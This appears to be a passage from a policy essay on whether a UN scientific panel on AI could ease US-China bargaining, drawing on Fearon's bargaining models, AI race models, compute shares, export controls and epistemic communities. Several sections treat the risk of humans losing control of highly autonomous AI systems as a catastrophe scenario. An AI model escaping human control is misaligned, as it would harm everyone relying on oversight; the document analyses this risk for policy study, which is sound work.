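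A panel could still help a lot. Suppose *p* is 0.5 but both states believe it is 0.1. At a discount rate of 10 percent, they would hold out for five years on average, and the result, counting the real danger, would be worth only about 0.67 a year to each. If a panel corrected their belief, the result would be worth 2 a year to each. The remaining gap between 2 and 3 comes from the dispute over terms, so better science about the risk can't close it.

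These figures describe the slowest outcome in Fearon's model. In other outcomes, one state may concede at the start. The model also allows only two agreements, which Fearon calls probably its most restrictive assumption. If states could propose any compromise and knew how much delay harmed each other, they would usually settle immediately. If they didn't know, long stand-offs could still occur, because a state can hold out to show that it can tolerate delay.

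Fearon's examples suggest that this happens in practice. The United States and the Soviet Union could not easily monitor each other's missiles until they had satellites in the early 1960s. When they later negotiated the SALT I treaty of 1972, the main obstacles were disagreements over which missiles to count and how many each side could have. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, American and European negotiators let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

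But negotiations are a biased sample, because states that expect any agreement to collapse have little reason to bargain hard. Fearon expects such states to sign vague texts, discuss monitoring or not negotiate at all. Governments have signed many vague texts on AI, which may mean that doubts about enforcement are stopping them before they reach hard bargaining over terms.

### Who has the compute

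Figures from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI show how unequal countries' starting positions are. In 2025, the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 percent. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The computing shares omit undisclosed clusters and are based on where the computers are located, although customers in other countries can rent them.

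Investment may widen the gap. The panel projects that five American companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, will make $770 billion in capital investments in 2026, about three times what the rest of the world spends. Several steps in making AI chips each depend on a single supplier with at least 80 percent of the market. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them.

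Most countries use AI that they can't build, inspect or fully adapt. The panel warns that these countries may gain access "while losing practical control" over standards and safeguards. A foreign supplier could also threaten to cut off computing power during an unrelated dispute. Both problems would remain even if every model were perfectly safe.

### A pause or a cap

Even if Washington and Beijing both accepted that building more AI compute was dangerous, they would still have to decide how much each could keep. The table applies three possible rules to their current shares, treating 1 percent of the known total as one unit.

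| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current levels | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 |
| Both cut by a third | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| Same ceiling for both | 15 | 15 | 1 to 1 |

The United States would presumably prefer a freeze, which keeps its lead. China would prefer the common ceiling, which removes that lead without requiring China to cut anything. Scientists could estimate how much each rule would reduce the danger. But if they found that a total of 60 units was safe, the two countries could stay within that limit by splitting it either 50 to 10 or 30 to 30.

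A pause on new models has the same problem. The country with the best models when the pause begins could keep using them, while its rival would have to stop trying to catch up. The leader may also refuse a pause because it expects better terms later. Fearon quotes a 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, who thought the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles wrote that this gave the United States bargaining power "which should not be cheaply relinquished". An American official looking at today's compute figures might make the same argument. A Chinese official who expected domestic chipmakers to catch up would also have a reason to wait.

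The AI industry is divided over a slowdown. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged one, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Meta has been trying to catch up with the leading developers. These interests may explain part of the split, though the executives could also sincerely disagree about the risk.

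### Chip exports and open models

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly on grounds of military use. China wants the chips and says the controls are meant to hold back its development. If a panel found that more compute made AI more dangerous, American officials could cite the finding to justify the controls. Chinese officials could reply that the danger is just as great in the United States, which has five times as much compute.

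Export controls also impose costs on the countries that enforce them. Dutch, Taiwanese and American firms lose sales, and China has more reason to develop its own suppliers. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. Washington's decision to allow at least those sales seems to have depended partly on money.

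Open-weight models raise a similar dispute. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model. This can make a country more independent because, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes, sensitive data can stay within its borders and the developer can't withdraw the model. But users can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer has almost no way to detect or stop misuse.

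Suppose, for illustration, that everyone agrees that releasing a model's weights will cause each country an expected loss of 2 through cyberattacks. A country with no advanced models wants the release because the independence it gains is worth 3. A country that already has such models gains only 0.5 and opposes it. The two countries would probably swap positions if they swapped circumstances, so their dispute is over distribution, not values.

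The countries that gain most from open models may also suffer most from attacks. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports, citing the World Development Report 2026, that high-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. A panel could help these countries by estimating the harm to them separately. Some might then prefer a foreign supplier with good safeguards, but they would still want a guarantee that it wouldn't cut them off.

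### Access and the Global Fund on AI

Developing countries also want help to use and test AI. In a February 2026 speech, Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power (UN, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). The $3 billion he asked for is about a day and a half of the capital spending that the UN panel projects for the five American companies. It could train many officials and researchers but could do little to change who builds frontier AI.

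Governments have avoided committing themselves to pay even this. In the Global Digital Compact, they asked the Secretary-General only for "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes the resulting options, all of which depend on someone choosing to pay. They include bonds backed by donors' future pledges, joint financing with development banks, and debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity.

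In November 2026 the fund was still a proposal, though a UN-backed network for building AI capacity had grown to 27 centres, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants in Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of AI chips that countries could share.

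In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) criticises the UN panel for describing AI concentration without recommending reforms that would redistribute control over compute, data and talent. He thinks the Global Fund could even increase dependence on technology companies if they contributed models, computing power and training. A country might build its own data centre and still need Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services, and OpenAI's models.

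The panel's mandate forbids it from prescribing policy, which is a partial defence. But it still says the Global Fund "may help", and it discusses private investment and credits for using companies' models. It could have assessed measures that shift control, such as publicly owned computing or competition law, in the same neutral way. McNeil's point about dependence is also sound, though for many countries the immediate alternative to foreign AI is probably very little AI. A clinic that needs a translation tool may reasonably care more about getting one than about who owns the chips.

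According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), an interviewer in Bridgetown asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a company's models in an emergency. She said it should, and that this had to be a condition of the sale. A large country might get such a condition by threatening to buy elsewhere, but Barbados has few ways to insist on it.

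### Who pays for safeguards and lost growth

Mottley also agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Everyone could agree on how likely such a hack was and still disagree about who should pay for it.

Suppose testing a model would cost its developer's country 5 and prevent an expected loss of 20, of which 18 would fall on other countries. The developer's country would spend 5 to avoid a loss of only 2, so it would refuse. Other countries could pay it to run the tests, and any sum between 3 and 18 would leave both sides better off. A liability rule could instead make the developer pay for all the damage, and it would then test the model to avoid a loss of 20. Both arrangements prevent the same harm, but they divide the cost of testing differently between the countries.

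The cost of slower growth is harder to divide because nobody has a good estimate of it. Developing countries fear missing out on AI's benefits, and a slowdown could delay cheaper medical advice or better crop forecasts. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that most economic studies of AI concern rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. Better research on poorer countries would help negotiators calculate fair compensation, but it would also help each government argue for more.

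Faster growth could also leave some countries worse off. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of a few companies, countries that rely on taxing wages could lose revenue while the profits go abroad. A government in that position might welcome a slowdown that its neighbours opposed, even if they all agreed about the risk of catastrophe.

### Whether a large enough danger makes division secondary

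The model partly supports the view that arguing over shares may seem petty if the danger is great enough. If a disaster causes a loss of *L* instead of 10, the average stand-off lasts 1/[*r*(1 + *pL*)] years. With a discount rate *r* of 10 percent and *p* at 0.1, raising *L* from 10 to 1,000 cuts the delay from five years to about five weeks. If the danger were high enough, each state might also restrain itself whatever its rival did, leaving them nothing to bargain over.

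There is some historical support too. The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests for years when the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war in October 1962. They signed a partial ban ten months later. Fear may have helped, but Fearon points out that the partial ban was also easy to monitor, whereas the two sides could not agree on inspections for a complete one.

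Two states that agree on the danger can still differ in how much they lose from delay. In another version of Fearon's model, the better agreement is worth 1 a year, the worse one is worth nothing, and each state loses between 1 and 2 a year while they argue. Each knows only its own loss. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a state that loses 2 a year concedes at once, one that loses 1.5 holds out for up to four years, and one that loses 1.2 holds out for up to eleven.

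The state that is less worried about AI is therefore more likely to get the terms it wants, so each state has a reason to appear unworried. A government that publicly endorsed an alarming report on AI might weaken its bargaining position, while one that praised the scientists but kept building data centres might get better terms. This is another reason not to judge what governments believe about AI from what they say.

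Even terrible losses don't always end a stand-off. Fearon gives the example of civil wars, which can go on for years although both sides would benefit from almost any settlement. The terms will govern the country for a long time, so each side thinks better terms are worth fighting for. Negotiations over an AI agreement could drag on for the same reason if the agreement would decide who leads in AI for decades.

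If the UN panel gives no probability of catastrophe, a government that wants to hold out can also tell itself that it has time. On present evidence, shared danger might speed up talks on risks that threaten all countries similarly, but it is unlikely to persuade either the United States or China to accept the other's preferred cap.

### What does help with distribution

Compensation deals with the problem more directly. In the example, suppose the state that gets its preferred agreement must pay the other 0.5 a year. The winner then receives 3.5 and the loser 2.5, so each has less to gain by holding out. At *p* = 0.1 and a discount rate of 10 percent, the average stand-off falls from five years to two. Raising *p* to 0.4 would shorten it by the same amount. But the payment also raises what each state can expect, from 2 a year to 2.5, which alarm doesn't do. If the payment is 1, both states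 get 3 under either agreement and have no reason to wait.

The Multilateral Fund for ozone did something similar, but it paid for a switch to other chemicals, and there is no safe substitute for leading in AI. A Global Fund could plausibly get many smaller countries to adopt common safety tests, but $3 billion would not compensate the United States or China for giving up a lead that either thinks could decide its security.

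Governments could instead link AI limits to other issues, as conjecture S2 suggests. Suppose a freeze on compute would be worth 2 to China and 4 to the United States, while a common ceiling would be worth 4 to China and 2 to the United States. If the United States also relaxed its chip controls, and this lost it 1 and gained China 3, the freeze would be worth 5 to China and 3 to the United States. Both would then prefer it to the ceiling. But the extra chips would also make it easier for China to break the freeze, so they may be a poor offer unless they come with inspections. Market access or tariff cuts would avoid this problem. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar argument in a message to the Bridgetown summit, saying that AI companies should have to accept a set of security principles before they could sell in a market.

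Adding members can help because it creates more possible trades, which is the reasoning behind conjecture M3. The Netherlands and Taiwan have chip technology that both great powers need, and large importers can offer access to their customers. Smaller countries could bargain together for a guarantee that suppliers won't cut them off. Many are new to the discussion; according to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI before.

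Poorer countries may also have a choice of partners. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization that month with 29 signatory countries. Competition between the great powers could get poorer countries better offers of technology and training, but it could also leave the world with two sets of rules, each designed to suit its sponsor.

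States could lower the stakes by making agreements shorter. In Fearon's model, they settle sooner when they expect the benefits of cooperation to last for less time, because there is less to gain by holding out. A two-year cap with a date for renegotiation should therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent one. But if the state that is ahead after two years could use its lead to stay ahead permanently, states would still have reason to hold out for a long time over the terms of even a short agreement.

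Some states may refuse any division of the gains, however generous, because they fear that a rival will later turn its share into military power or use it for blackmail. Fearon treats this as a separate problem from bargaining, because the rival can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. China might turn down even good terms for accepting an American lead in AI, because it would have to trust the United States to honour them once China could no longer enforce them.

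## Doubts about rivals' intentions and conduct

A government that accepts the science and likes the terms of an AI agreement may still refuse to sign because it doesn't trust its rival. It may not know what the rival wants, what the rival is doing, or how far ahead the rival is. American officials could know exactly how many chips China has without knowing whether China wants them for economic growth or military dominance. Even if they were sure it wanted military dominance, they might not be able to tell what a particular data centre was training.

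A panel that reviews published research can do little about these doubts. Papers and public tests show roughly how good released models are, which gives a partial picture of who is ahead. They leave out models that companies use only internally and any that governments train in secret. They also reveal almost nothing about what a government would do with a powerful system, because governments don't publish such plans.

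### Why states mislead each other

Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" explains why states often don't tell each other the truth. Each state knows more than its rivals about its own strength and willingness to fight, and it can get a better deal by misrepresenting them. Koremenos and colleagues similarly observe that states are reluctant to disclose information that could make them more vulnerable.

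States may exaggerate their strength or hide it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a Cold War example of each. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had 40. South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 and kept them secret, partly to avoid isolation or retaliation. A panel reading the open literature would probably have missed both deceptions.

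Even honest states can alarm each other. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the steps a state takes to protect itself often make its rivals less safe. The rivals then arm themselves, and everyone ends up less secure. The problem is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending.

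AI makes it hard to tell defence from attack, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a state repair its own systems or break into someone else's. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that hedging, similarly, may seem reasonable to the government doing it and aggressive to others. Whether AI favours attackers or defenders is partly a scientific question, so a panel could reduce the security dilemma if it found that defenders had the advantage. The UN panel doesn't yet know which side will gain more in cyberspace.

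### When knowing a rival's strength raises the risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that an AI race can become more dangerous when each side knows how advanced the other is.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

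Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which would give it an expected payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore holds back only if

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

If the leader were any more careful than this, the runner-up could overtake. When *e* is 1, a lead of 0.9 allows a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 percent chance.

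If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can assume that it is probably ahead and take more care. Only weak teams take large risks, so a reckless winner is likely only when every team is weak. But when all the capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will cut corners if they are close together. For two teams, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

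| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

When *μ* is 4, capability matters much more than recklessness, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge only when enmity is low and the range of capability is narrow. Complete ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has an even chance of winning and would endanger its own victory by dropping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard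 AI would be to build. They also warned that keeping capabilities secret could make it harder to build trust.

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their version, two states race, and a state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A side with a lead of 0.3 wins 65 percent of the time when *m* is 2, 86 percent when it is 6, and almost always when it is 20.

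When the states learn each other's capabilities, they may relax if they are far apart or cut corners if they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9 and *μ* is 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. If luck matters a lot, two evenly matched states gain little by dropping precautions, so knowing that they are close does less harm.

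A more decisive race is usually also riskier. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb. The United States greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test, even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

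An AI panel could make a race more dangerous by clarifying how to build a powerful system. It could also make a race safer by correcting exaggerated claims that rapid progress is certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that such claims may lead states to take needless risks.

The historical cases illustrate the model but don't really test it. The United States expanded its missile force from 40 in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, after learning it was far ahead, so fear of being behind can't explain most of the expansion. The model also leaves out spying and voluntary disclosure, two of the main ways states learn about each other.

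Both models also assume that the most bitter enemies would consider a disaster no worse than a rival's safe victory. A government that feared human extinction would probably disagree. Roussel and colleagues allow for much worse disasters in their model, and also vary how uncertain states are about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, and expresses the harm from a disaster as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

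| Uncertainty about the technology | Harm needed to pause if the rival also pauses | Harm needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause much easier to sustain, because neither state can be confident that sprinting would win the race. An honest panel would have to report both evidence that superintelligence is feasible, which would work against a pause, and evidence that it would be very harmful if it escaped control, which would favour one.

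Knowing who is ahead can also help states make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a model in which a state that is behind and not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Such a state might accept the pact fairly readily, but both sides would first have to agree on who was behind.

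### How Washington and Beijing see each other

American officials often describe AI as a contest. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race", and in it President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also tells officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, so their suspicion extends to the kind of institution that would host a panel. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has argued against regulation by citing the risk of losing ground to competitors. It adds that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

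Some American commentators are similarly pessimistic. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in 2025 that pausing alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to Roussel and colleagues. It cited an announcement by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, of a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The institute was treating one company's ambitions as evidence of what China will do, and a Chinese analyst could draw the same conclusion about the United States from OpenAI's plans.

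Chinese officials more often present their country as a partner that others are shutting out. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. At Davos that January, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had said of AI that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence. Yet China's 2017 AI plan aims for world leadership by 2030. An American official could take the speeches as sincere or as an attempt to win allies and weaken the chip controls.

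Public statements are weak evidence of what officials privately believe, because officials also use them to justify budgets and please voters or party leaders. The statements are still consistent with a security dilemma, in which a government that fears coming second tries to lead for defensive reasons, but its rival sees only a wish to dominate. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 might help them understand each other's aims, though each would still have reasons to mislead the other.

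### What a state reveals by joining a panel

Governments could look at what their rivals join for evidence of good intentions. Joining a panel demands too little of a government to reveal much about its intentions, so accepting inspections is a better test.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival wants restraint. If 95 percent of states that want restraint would join a panel, and 90 percent of states that want dominance would too, seeing the rival join raises that estimate to only 51 percent. If 80 percent of states that want restraint would accept inspections, but only 10 percent of states that want dominance would, seeing the rival accept them raises the estimate to 89 percent.

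Inspections are informative because a cheat has more to lose from them than an honest state does. Both have to reveal some secrets, but the cheat also risks being caught. In the same example, a rival's refusal to join the panel would lower the estimate to 33 percent. But that could be misleading, because a government may stay out for other reasons, such as a general dislike of UN bodies.

The UN panel is an even weaker signal of governments' intentions than the IPCC, which governments join as members. The UN panel's American and Chinese experts don't represent their governments, so their presence doesn't commit either government to anything.

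Inspections also have limits. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections. Inspectors may find it easier to count AI chips than to judge the models trained on them. Scholefield and colleagues cite research describing compute as detectable and quantifiable, but also report that the UK's AI Security Institute doesn't think current tests can certify a system as safe. A cautious state might also refuse inspections for fear that they would expose military secrets or help someone steal its models.

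Inspectors can check what a state is doing now, but its rivals also worry about what it will do once it is much stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this problem as a signalling game. State A knows whether it would violate State B's sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage from AI, but B doesn't. Before gaining that advantage, A can send a signal that changes what it would later get from exploiting B. If A could break a promise without penalty, the promise wouldn't affect its later choice, so B would have little reason to believe it.

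### What the UN panel may not study

Doubts about rivals are probably strongest over military AI, which the UN panel isn't allowed to assess. Section 4.2 of its report quotes General Assembly resolution 79/325, which says the panel's activities "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The same rule covers the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum that is supposed to discuss the panel's work.

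The boundary is hard to draw because many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. The panel can report that a commercial model finds serious flaws in software, and military planners will read that finding too. But the panel can't assess how armed forces might use such a model or whether either side could strike first with it. This restriction probably made the panel easier for governments to accept, since few would want outside scientists examining their weapons. Governments would therefore need a different forum, with powers of inspection, to deal with many of the doubts Jervis described.

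### When restraint no longer depends on good intentions

The best reply to these doubts is that a panel may not need to reveal what a rival wants. If nobody can control a powerful AI system, even a state that wants to dominate the world has a selfish reason not to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that the assumptions behind a race are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race could provoke a war between great powers or end with both sides losing control of the technology.

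In the two-state game, a state that wants security prefers mutual restraint when the probability of disaster, *p*, is above 0.2. If a state that wants dominance values racing alone at 9 − 10*p* instead of 5 − 10*p*, it prefers mutual restraint only when *p* is above 0.6. At *p* = 0.5, a state therefore has good reason to worry about which kind of rival it faces. At *p* = 0.7, both kinds prefer mutual restraint, but the state that wants dominance will hold back only if it is at least 50 percent confident that its rival will too.

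The danger would therefore have to outweigh the prize even for an ambitious state. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". This finding is a useful start, but it covers only today's methods and includes no probability of disaster. A government very confident in its own engineers could accept the finding and still expect them to solve the problem before a rival did.

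Each state would also have to know that the other believed the finding. Suppose both governments privately accept that *p* is 0.5, so that a state that wants security needs confidence of 0.25 in its rival's restraint before it will hold back. The first government thinks its rival is certain to race if the rival rejects the finding, and has an even chance of holding back if the rival accepts it. If the first government puts the chance of acceptance at 40 percent, its confidence in the rival's restraint is only 0.2, so it races. At 60 percent, its confidence is 0.3 and it holds back. The rival faces the same calculation. Both governments could therefore fear AI and still race because neither realised that the other feared it too.

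Publishing a report lets each government know that the other has seen it, but not that the other believes it. A public endorsement may not help much, because a state that planned to race would also want its rival to think it was alarmed and slowing down. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective fact in their model. They leave each state's beliefs about that harm, and about the other's beliefs, for later work. This is a large gap if the argument for a panel depends on those beliefs.

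Finally, the finding would have to cover the systems that states want to race for. If only the most autonomous systems seemed uncontrollable, each state could try to build something just short of them, and would again need to know how close its rival was to doing the same. The finding would also have to apply to military systems, whose designers might claim to have better controls than commercial developers. A government that believed the finding could show it by restricting its own military and commercial projects and letting its rival check. Those restrictions would set back a state that secretly planned to race, so accepting them would be much stronger evidence of belief than praising the report.

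## Whether a panel can change what states want

Separating the obstacles to an AI agreement assumes that a panel can change what governments believe without changing what they want. Koremenos and colleagues make the separation easier by taking states' preferences as given. If a panel also changes preferences, nobody can remove a factual disagreement "with everything else unchanged", so the test for a binding obstacle becomes less reliable. A report might settle few facts and still bring an agreement closer by making a government less eager to race.

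Part of this objection depends on what counts as a preference. A report rarely changes a government's basic goals, such as survival and prosperity. But the government's preferences between policies also depend on what it expects each policy to achieve, so they can change when its beliefs do.

In the two-state game, a state gained 5 by racing alone, before counting the risk. That figure depends partly on a guess about how long a lead in AI would last. Suppose a panel showed that rivals catch up within months, so the lead is worth only 3.5. With a 10 percent risk of losing 10 in a disaster, racing alone would bring 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. The state would then restrain itself if it was at least two-thirds confident that its rival would too, even though its basic goals and its estimate of the danger had not changed.

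### Experts who teach governments their interests

Some political scientists make a bolder claim, which is that governments facing a new technical problem often don't know what their interests are until experts tell them. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, calls the experts who do this an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise and share four things:

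- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and what different policies would do
- standards for judging evidence
- a policy project that they think will improve people's lives

The process usually starts with uncertainty, often after a crisis. Leaders who can't tell which policy serves them ask specialists, who either name the country's interests or describe the problem so that leaders can work out those interests themselves. Some of the specialists then take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their views become routine. A government they have persuaded may then persuade others.

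The most relevant evidence for AI comes from nuclear weapons. Adler (1992) traces the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles, to a group of American arms-control experts. They argued that such defences could make both sides less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. The US government based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on their ideas. The experts therefore changed what a government wanted, on a subject as sensitive as military AI. This does not show that a panel could do the same, since these experts were advising their own government. The Soviet Union may also have signed because it feared losing an expensive race in missile defence. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

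A good deal of evidence points the other way. Haas acknowledges that studies of scientists' influence on American policy had found it slight and temporary at best. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who planned the postwar economy, and found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict. Cross (2013) observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research was limited to single case studies of groups of scientists. Such studies can show how experts succeeded in one case, but they provide little evidence of how often experts fail.

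Settling the facts can also leave preferences unchanged. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) reports that decades of studies converged on the view that approved genetically modified crops were no riskier to health than ordinary ones. The global debate then moved to ethics, economics and governance.

AI researchers as a whole don't form an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Haas treats economists as a profession and says only a subgroup with shared values and a shared project, such as the Keynesians, could qualify. Researchers who fear losing control of AI might qualify, but so might those who think the fear is exaggerated. Bommasani describes some experts who claim that AI will entirely replace human labour by 2027 and others who consider AI an important but normal technology. When experts split into factions,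 Haas expects politics to decide the issue.

Many AI experts work for the companies that a treaty would restrict. By Oweke's count, four of the UN panel's forty members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups by how they respond to evidence against their position. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. A researcher whose salary depends on a company's next model would have a financial reason not to withdraw.

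These divisions may not be fatal, because Adler found that the arms-control community was also made up of factions with some common ground. AI experts agree on some things too, including the UN panel's finding that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. But even a united expert community would leave much of the distrust between rival states in place. Haas says governments want such experts to explain how social and physical processes work, not to guess at other states' intentions.

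### Common knowledge

A public report could affect behaviour without telling any government something new, because it can make a finding common knowledge. A finding is common knowledge when every government knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that it knows, and so on. A gap at any level can prevent cooperation.

Two governments can both fear AI and still race because neither knows that the other fears it too. They can also race when one of them does know. Suppose A and B both accept a finding that the risk of disaster is 50 percent, and A's spies have discovered that B accepts it. B will hold back only if it sees at least a 25 percent chance that A will too. B knows nothing about A's view and puts that chance at 20 percent, so it races. A can predict this and races too, even though it knows that both governments accept the finding.

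A public meeting can close all these gaps at once. When IPCC delegations approve a sentence together, each delegation sees the others agree and knows that they saw it agree. Common knowledge may also have helped in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, where the players who knew the threshold also knew that everyone else did.

The weakness of this route is that governments can publicly approve a finding without believing it, so their approval doesn't make their beliefs common knowledge. Common knowledge can also do harm. If a panel publicly concluded that a decisive breakthrough was close and fairly safe, each government would know that its rivals had a new reason to hurry.

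Common knowledge could help with AI only if governments had a finding specific enough to affect their choices and a public way to accept it. The UN panel currently provides neither, because it gives no probability of disaster and its members don't speak for their governments. If the United States and China jointly endorsed even one precise sentence about the danger, that might therefore build more confidence than a longer report would.

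### New coalitions at home

A state's policy depends partly on who is winning the argument inside it, and a scientific report can give a weak ministry, an opposition party or a campaign group a better case. Haas notes that scientific findings that reach the news and alarm the public can themselves create the shock that makes leaders act. West Germany, for example, changed its position on acid rain in 1982, after Germans began to fear for their forests.

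Domestic politics can just as easily push the other way. At the British AI summit in 2023, Vice-President Kamala Harris said that the United States wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", as Bommasani recounts. At the Paris summit in 2025, her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. The American election is a much more likely cause of this change than the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which appeared just before the Paris summit.

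Opponents can also stop a scientific consensus from influencing politics. David Hess's *Epistemic Rift* identifies three methods they used against climate science in the United States: suppressing climate scientists directly, funding contrarian scientists and politicians through industry, and cutting government research. The consensus survived among scientists, but it no longer set the terms of the political debate.

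This route therefore needs a domestic group that gains from the finding and is strong enough to use it. For AI, such a group could include workers who fear for their jobs and the executives who have called for a slowdown. It would face wealthy opponents, who would find Hess's second method unusually easy because serious researchers already disagree about where AI is heading, so there would be no need to invent a scientific controversy.

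### Expertise for governments that have none

A government without AI specialists may have no considered position on frontier AI for a panel to change. It might copy an ally's policy or rely on a company trying to sell it something. A panel could help it work out its own interests, for example by explaining how an attack on a foreign model could affect domestic banks.

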